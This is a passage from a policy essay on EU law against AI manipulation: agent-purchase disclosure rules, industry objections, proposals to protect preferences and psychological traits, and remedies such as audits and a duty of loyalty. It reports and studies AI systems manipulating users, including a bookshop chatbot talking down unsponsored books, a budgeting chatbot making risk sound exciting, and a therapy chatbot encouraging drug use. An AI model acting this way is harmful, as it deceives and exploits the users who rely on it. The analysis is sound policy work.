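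An agent whose provider is paid for proposing a purchase, or has another conflict of interest with the seller, must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation each time, even if the consumer has opted out of all confirmations. An agent funded by subscriptions could therefore buy someone's washing powder automatically, but one that earns commission from the manufacturer would have to ask first.

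This is one of the proposal's better ideas, because it gives companies a commercial reason to avoid conflicts of interest. People use agents to save trouble, so an agent that keeps interrupting them is less useful. But the rule works best when the alternative is an automatic purchase. If the agent has already persuaded someone that they want the product, asking them to confirm the purchase may achieve very little. The rule also doesn't cover investment firms such as Anna's, because Article 26 excludes financial services.

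### What businesses say

Three retail associations responded to the proposal the day after its publication. In their joint statement, published in EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), they call for better enforcement of existing law and warn that the new rules would overburden retailers who already comply. They also complain of unfair competition from sellers outside the EU who ignore the rules, and they accept a stronger role for the Commission in large cases if its powers are clear and proportionate. A study they published in 2024 had concluded that existing law was largely adequate for dark patterns.

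DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology industry trade association, had made a similar argument before the proposal came out. It wrote that "the problem lies in uneven enforcement", not a lack of rules. It also opposed making companies prove that their practices are fair, arguing that this would encourage them to be overcautious.

Domínguez de Olazábal partly agrees with these groups, conceding that existing law often already prohibits deceptive design. They disagree about why it has spread anyway. Businesses blame weak enforcement, whereas Domínguez de Olazábal also blames the legal requirement for a complex assessment of each case, which a list of banned practices avoids. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since a regulator with few staff can enforce a simple ban more easily than a complicated test.

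A list works best against tricks that look the same every time, such as a fake claim that a product has almost sold out. It works less well against chatbots, which can manipulate people with new sentences each time. The retailers' complaint about extra costs is therefore stronger if the new rules mostly duplicate old ones and leave the harder cases to the same general tests. But the Commission expects its proposals to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026), although this estimate includes the value of their time.

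### A bookshop that talks down its own books

Suppose an online bookshop in France adds a chatbot. Publishers pay to promote some thrillers. The chatbot labels these "Sponsored" and praises them warmly, but describes the other thrillers flatly or mentions that some readers find them slow. The persuasive e-book chatbot behaved much like this.

**The Digital Services Act** would be almost no help. A bookshop that sells only its own stock isn't a platform, and if it publishes customers' reviews, it can argue that these are a minor feature. A marketplace where other companies sell books is a platform, but the chatbot's sales pitch is a commercial practice, so the directive applies instead of Article 25, just as it would for the bookshop.

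**The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive** does apply. If the bookshop had hidden the sponsorship, the case would be fairly easy, because the directive always bans undisclosed paid placement in search results, and a list of thrillers that a chatbot produces on request closely resembles those. With the labels in place, a regulator would have to examine what the chatbot wrote. A made-up complaint that readers find a book slow would be misleading, but the chatbots in the experiment seldom needed to make false claims.

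The regulator could argue that a chatbot hides important information if it appears to search the whole catalogue for the shopper but leaves out the good points of any book that no one has paid to promote. The bookshop would reply that every shop promotes some of its products, and that an observant shopper who sees the label knows this. The regulator has a strong answer in the experiment, where the labels made very little difference to what people chose. A similar test of the bookshop's own chatbot would be even stronger evidence. The low price of a novel wouldn't matter, since the directive has no threshold for harm. The outcome would still be uncertain, because the regulator would have to persuade a court that selective praise impairs an informed decision and isn't just ordinary salesmanship.

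The Digital Fairness Act would leave those arguments available and add Article 10. The tactic doesn't resemble the fake notifications or complicated refusals on the list of dark patterns, so the regulator would probably need the general ban on manipulative interfaces, which would again raise the question of what counts as manipulation. The ban could still help, because the regulator could challenge how the whole chatbot works instead of challenging its descriptions one at a time.

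Article 26 would matter only if the chatbot could complete the purchase itself. Legal 500 confirms that the article would cover a retailer's own assistant, which would then have to disclose the publisher's payment and ask the shopper to confirm. But shoppers in the labelled version of the experiment already knew which books were sponsored and chose for themselves. The disclosure, like a label, would also not change how the chatbot describes the other books. A rule requiring the chatbot to treat sponsored and unsponsored products the same way would be more direct, and a regulator could check compliance by comparing what the chatbot writes about a book before and after its publisher starts paying.

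## The proposal to protect preferences and psychological traits

EU law mostly concerns whether a company has distorted what someone does or buys. Matija Franklin of University College London and several colleagues argue that it should also protect people's preferences and the psychological traits that make them easy to influence. They began publishing the argument in 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft.

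### Four premises and a list of amendments

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls for a "preference science" to study how AI systems change what people want. In March 2023, the same group turned the idea into policy in an article on the OECD's website, *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*. Their argument has four premises:

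1. AI systems change people's preferences as well as their behaviour.
2. Changes in behaviour carry over into other parts of life.
3. People differ in measurable psychological traits, and AI systems can exploit the differences.
4. A law about distorted behaviour and a few vulnerable groups misses much of this influence.

They conclude that the law should cover all of it. The experiments on posters and holidays give the first premise some support. The third premise has weaker support than the papers suggest. For example, Franklin and colleagues cite the 2017 Facebook ad campaigns as evidence that messages can exploit personality, but Facebook didn't assign viewers to those ads at random.

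The table lists the main changes the group proposed.

| Proposed change | In the AI Act's final ban? |
|---|---|
| Cover techniques that aren't subliminal | Yes |
| Require informed consent for experiments that materially alter behaviour | No |
| Audit products for "sludge", meaning design that serves a company by making good choices harder or bad ones easier | No |
| Count harm to people's time and autonomy | No |
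| Protect "psychological traits", not just "personality traits" | No, and personality traits are gone too |
| Ban the distortion of preferences as well as behaviour | No |

Harm to time would apply to the companion apps that delay people who say goodbye, but the group doesn't suggest how much lost time would be too much. If manipulation harms autonomy by definition, including harm to autonomy would mean that the harm requirement no longer excludes any manipulative practice. The group may not mind, since the OECD article says the change would in effect create a right not to be manipulated.

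The rule on experiments draws on the Nuremberg Code, which requires consent in medical research. Under it, Facebook would have needed permission from everyone whose feed it altered in 2012. But companies compare versions of their products all the time, so the rule's reach depends largely on which changes in behaviour count as material. Consent could also become another box to tick, like the ones Sky Betting showed RTM.

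### A preference changed now, a harmful act later

Franklin and colleagues' best argument for protecting preferences is that a system could distort someone's preferences and so cause harmful behaviour much later. If a law covers only distorted behaviour, there might be no violation to find when the preferences are distorted.

Suppose a trading platform offers a free budgeting chatbot and instructs it to make saving sound dull and risk sound exciting, but never to recommend an investment. Tom is 24 and has nothing to invest. He uses the chatbot for a year and comes to love the idea of a big bet. Three years later he inherits €60,000, opens an account on the platform and loses most of the money.

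The AI Act's wording might cover this, because the ban includes practices with the objective of distorting behaviour and does not specify how soon the behaviour must follow. Proof is the bigger difficulty. By the time Tom trades, friends, news and rising markets have also influenced him for three years, and the platform can blame any of them. If the chatbot had learned from users' ratings to encourage risk-taking, there might also be no instruction to use as evidence against the platform.

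Under a rule on preferences, a regulator could act in the first year by giving some volunteers this chatbot and others a neutral one for a few months, then comparing their appetite for risk. But the group has published two versions of the rule. The 2023 paper proposes banning AI systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort preferences, and doesn't mention harm. A shorter version on the OECD's website, *Vague concepts in the EU AI Act will not protect citizens*, adds that the distortion must be likely to cause significant harm. With that condition, the regulator would still have to show that a taste for risk will probably lead to serious losses, which is much of what made Tom's case hard to prove. Without it, the rule might cover an advertising system that gives people a taste for oat milk.

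The example also assumes that the new preference lasts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that conversations with AI moved people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points. Among the 2,782 participants who were asked again 5 to 10 months later, the effect had fallen to 1.9 points. Changes in habits may last somewhat better. *How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?* (Mehic, 2026) pooled studies of nudges towards greener behaviour and found clear effects up to 60 days later, with more mixed results after that.

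A preference that lasts must then lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Across two studies with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But how much a version of the chatbot changed attitudes didn't clearly predict how many signatures it won. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first study and 0.18 across eight in the second, neither clearly different from zero. Telling the chatbot to focus on information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of the eight ways to get signatures. Attitudes moved mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures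 came mostly from people who already did.

These comparisons are between versions of a chatbot, not between individuals, and participants had the chance to sign within minutes, so they are weak evidence of what a year of daily conversation would do to someone like Tom. But they do weaken the group's argument that even a lawmaker who cares only about behaviour should protect preferences, because preferences drive behaviour. A better argument may be that secretly giving Tom a love of gambling wrongs him even if he never inherits anything.

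### Whether influence carries over into other areas

The OECD article's example of carry-over is moral licensing, in which doing something good makes people feel free to do something bad. On this theory, an app that nudged users to give to charity might make them a little less honest at work.

In a 2001 experiment by Monin and Miller, participants chose one of five job applicants, one of whom was clearly the best. For some participants, the best applicant was a white woman or a Black man, so they could choose that person and feel they had shown they weren't prejudiced. These participants were then more willing than the others to say that a different job would suit a man, or a white person, better. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a repeat of the experiment with 932 Americans. The effect on the question about race was close to zero, and the effect on the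 question about gender was in the opposite direction.

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* pooled 91 studies and estimated an effect of 0.31 standard deviations, but published studies had found larger effects than unpublished ones. According to Xiao and colleagues, correcting for this bias reduces the estimate to 0.18 by one method and slightly below zero by another.

*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation for the failed replications. Across 115 experiments, after correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 standard deviations when participants knew someone was watching and roughly zero when nobody was. People may behave worse after a good deed because they have already impressed an audience. Most people use chatbots alone, so they would have little reason to behave this way unless the chatbot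 itself feels like an audience. This evidence is indirect, because studies with and without an observer may differ in other ways. The analysis also left out shopping, diet and exercise, which many companies want to influence.

Research on green behaviour has found similar results. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) found that getting people to do one green thing raised their intention to do another by 0.17 standard deviations but barely affected what they did (−0.03). One behaviour was most likely to encourage another when the two were similar. An average near zero can also hide real effects on a few people. In *Unpacking the side effects of social norm nudges* (Picard, 2026), a message about social norms made people more inclined to choose vegetarian food, but the increase came from one subgroup, which then gave less to charity.

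The clearest evidence involving AI comes from experiments set in an imaginary clinic. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people classify tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic errors. The task was easy enough to do well without help, but people who had used the AI kept making the same errors after it stopped making suggestions. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants classified 60 samples with the AI and then 25 alone. Warning them about AI errors made them less likely to pick up the bias, but they still made more mistakes than people who had worked alone throughout.

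So people can learn a bad habit from an AI system and keep it, at least for a few minutes. But the habit carried over from one set of tissue samples to the next, which doesn't show that habits learned in medicine carry over to the rest of life.

The group's two mechanisms would also have opposite effects. If people come to like what they have chosen, someone an app nudges into donating should donate again, but if moral licensing is at work, they should be less generous next time. A regulator who knows only that an app changed one behaviour can't predict what will happen to the others. The law would therefore have to require evidence of carry-over for the particular product rather than presume it.

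### Changes that people welcome

A friend who cooks well can give someone a taste for mushrooms, and good teachers change what their pupils care about. Nobody in this debate wants to ban such influence, and the group would prohibit only manipulation and distortion. But a "distorted" preference implies an undistorted one to compare it with, and each of the eight ways of scoring a system that Carroll and colleagues considered had a flaw.

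Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, agree that there is no easy baseline. They reject comparing users' preferences with what they would have been without the system, because some users are glad that it changed them. Instead, they would ask about people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Ashton and Franklin say that one of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, so an app that changed this would benefit him. Someone with a guilty pleasure might object to an app that encouraged it. Meta-preferences also tend to be more stable than other preferences. Walking past a burger restaurant can change what a person wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy.

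People also care about how they come to change. The 2022 paper on preference change suggests that most people would accept methods of changing their preferences that serve their interests, help them towards goals they already have and let them reflect.

Ashton and Franklin would like recommender systems to get users' consent before changing their tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. They admit that a system could get around this by changing users' meta-preferences first. Consent is also hard to give for a change that neither the user nor the company can predict. The approach looks more useful for regulators than for recommender systems. A regulator could describe the budgeting chatbot's instructions to a sample of its users and ask whether they would have agreed to them. Most would presumably say no, and the regulator would not need to decide how much Tom ought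 to like risk.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, adds that refusing to adapt to individuals isn't neutral either. A model trained on everyone's averaged preferences pushes its users towards majority tastes, which Gârbacea calls a form of manipulation. That use of the word is too broad, since a product can serve most people badly without manipulating them. But every chatbot affects some people's preferences, whether or not it adapts to individuals.

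### Traits that are hard to measure

Franklin and colleagues define psychological traits as "relatively stable" characteristics, which might exclude suggestibility and the other less stable traits they want to protect. The shorter OECD version omits the word "stable" and covers any property of human psychology that someone measures or infers from data, which would include boredom and grief. Grief can make a person much easier to exploit than any personality trait does, so the wider definition is probably better, even if "trait" is then the wrong word.

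Good measurements of vulnerability are scarce. *Vulnerability to and acceptability of different types of sludge* (2025) notes that little is known about who is most vulnerable to sludge. It surveyed 1,591 people in Ireland about how vulnerable they felt. This method works for broken links and rude staff, but not for influence that people don't notice.

The best answer is in the group's first OECD article, which says that differences between people count as vulnerabilities "if they are measured and exploited". Under that wording, a regulator could examine what the company guessed about its customers and how it used the guesses, without having to measure anyone's suggestibility. Acting on a wrong guess might still be illegal, though it would be less likely to cause harm.

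This also deals with most of the worry that protecting traits would mean collecting more psychological data. A company could comply by not profiling people at all, and auditors could use invented customers, as the researchers did with the simulated therapy patients. Meta-preferences pose a bigger privacy problem. A system can't follow Tom's wishes about his own tastes without learning those wishes, and Ashton and Franklin propose that it show users the preferences it has inferred and ask for corrections. Those corrections would make the profile more accurate, and so more useful to anyone who wanted to exploit it.

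### Personalisation, therapy and free expression

A tutor that gives an anxious student smaller steps is using a psychological trait, and few people would want to stop it. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which a model may freely adapt its style, tone and level of detail to the user. The model would need safeguards when it adapts on sensitive topics or for vulnerable people, and it would have to give everyone the same facts and safety information. Users could inspect, correct and delete what the system had inferred about them, and outsiders would audit the system. Gârbacea also warns of "preference laundering", in which a system slowly shifts what users want towards its own goals and then appears to serve their wishes.

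Under Gârbacea's scheme, the e-book chatbots' warm praise for sponsored books and flat descriptions of the rest might count as mere differences in style, even though style can persuade users.

Parliament's 2023 text exempted approved therapeutic uses from the Act's ban if patients gave specific informed consent. Franklin and colleagues thought this reasonable but feared that any app could claim a therapeutic purpose in its terms of service. They wanted a licensing system for AI therapies, but conceded that the EU had no common route for approving digital treatments. Only Belgium and Germany had national routes. Strict licensing could therefore have kept some useful apps off the market in other countries, but only those that relied on techniques the Act would otherwise ban. A chatbot that openly helps someone face a fear of flying, for example, wouldn't need the exemption.

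Free expression is a more serious objection. A vegetarian group that builds a chatbot to discourage people from eating meat is changing preferences materially and on purpose. Frischmann and Benesch, in *Friction in Design Regulation*, argue that American law leaves more room for design rules than people assume. They compare rules that add friction to a product to limits on the time, place and manner of speech, such as a ban on loudspeakers at night. A rule against obstructing a user who says goodbye might count as such a limit. A ban on distorting preferences fits the category less well, because a regulator would probably have to study what the chatbot said about meat. Defenders of the ban could reply that it restricts the method of persuasion and not the opinion, so it would prohibit only false claims about slaughterhouses. That distinction is sensible for lies but much harder to apply to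 an appeal to guilt.

### What existing law leaves out

Some critics, such as the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, think Europe already has enough rules. The AI Act has also moved some way towards the group's position since 2022. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a company can use its compliance with data protection and platform law to help show that it complies with the AI Act's bans.

The two main gaps this leaves are non-commercial influence and changes in preference that haven't yet led to a harmful decision. A general ban on distorting preferences would cover both, but regulators would then have to judge people's tastes. Several narrower rules could fill part of these gaps.

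One rule would let companies infer that someone is lonely, in debt or impulsive, but forbid them to use the inference to sell to that person or keep them online. ChatGPT could use its note that a user feels lonely to reply more kindly, but not to time an ad. An auditor could check this by sending the same messages from two accounts, one with the note and one without. The rule would be hard to apply to software that never puts its inferences into words. Sky Betting's models flagged "abnormally high activity", not addiction, so lawmakers would have to include any score that mostly picks out vulnerable people, whatever the company calls it.

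Another option is to separate advice from sales, so that no assistant people consult for advice has a financial interest in what they choose. This would have stopped both the persuasive e-book chatbot and the one that sold Anna a risky fund, without anyone having to define manipulation. But it would also remove a source of income that pays for free services, and it wouldn't address political slant or companion apps, which often sell nothing in the conversation itself.

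Audits could go further, because they can examine what a company intended. *Dark patterns and sludge audits*, by Mills, Whittle and colleagues, offers policymakers a framework for examining interfaces, and a similar audit of a chatbot would start with its instructions. An auditor would immediately spot an instruction to make saving sound dull. Training goals are less revealing. The therapy chatbot that encouraged drug use had been trained only to win approval, which sounds harmless, so auditors would have to test what a system does as well as examine its purpose. *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* describes "performative power", a measure of a firm's ability to change its users' behaviour. A high score wouldn't prove wrongdoing, but it could help a regulator decide where to look first.

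A duty of loyalty would come closest to what Franklin's group wants. It would require a company to put users' interests ahead of its own when advising them, as a lawyer does with a client. It could protect Tom's tastes and his weaknesses without listing either, since a loyal adviser wouldn't secretly teach a client to enjoy risk. The duty would be harder to apply to Alice, who asked her assistant to help her eat well and ended up happy with junk food, though a loyal assistant would at least have asked her before giving up on the original plan. The duty also makes sense only where people are relying on advice, and people don't expect a mattress company's sponsored agent to recommend a rival's mattress.
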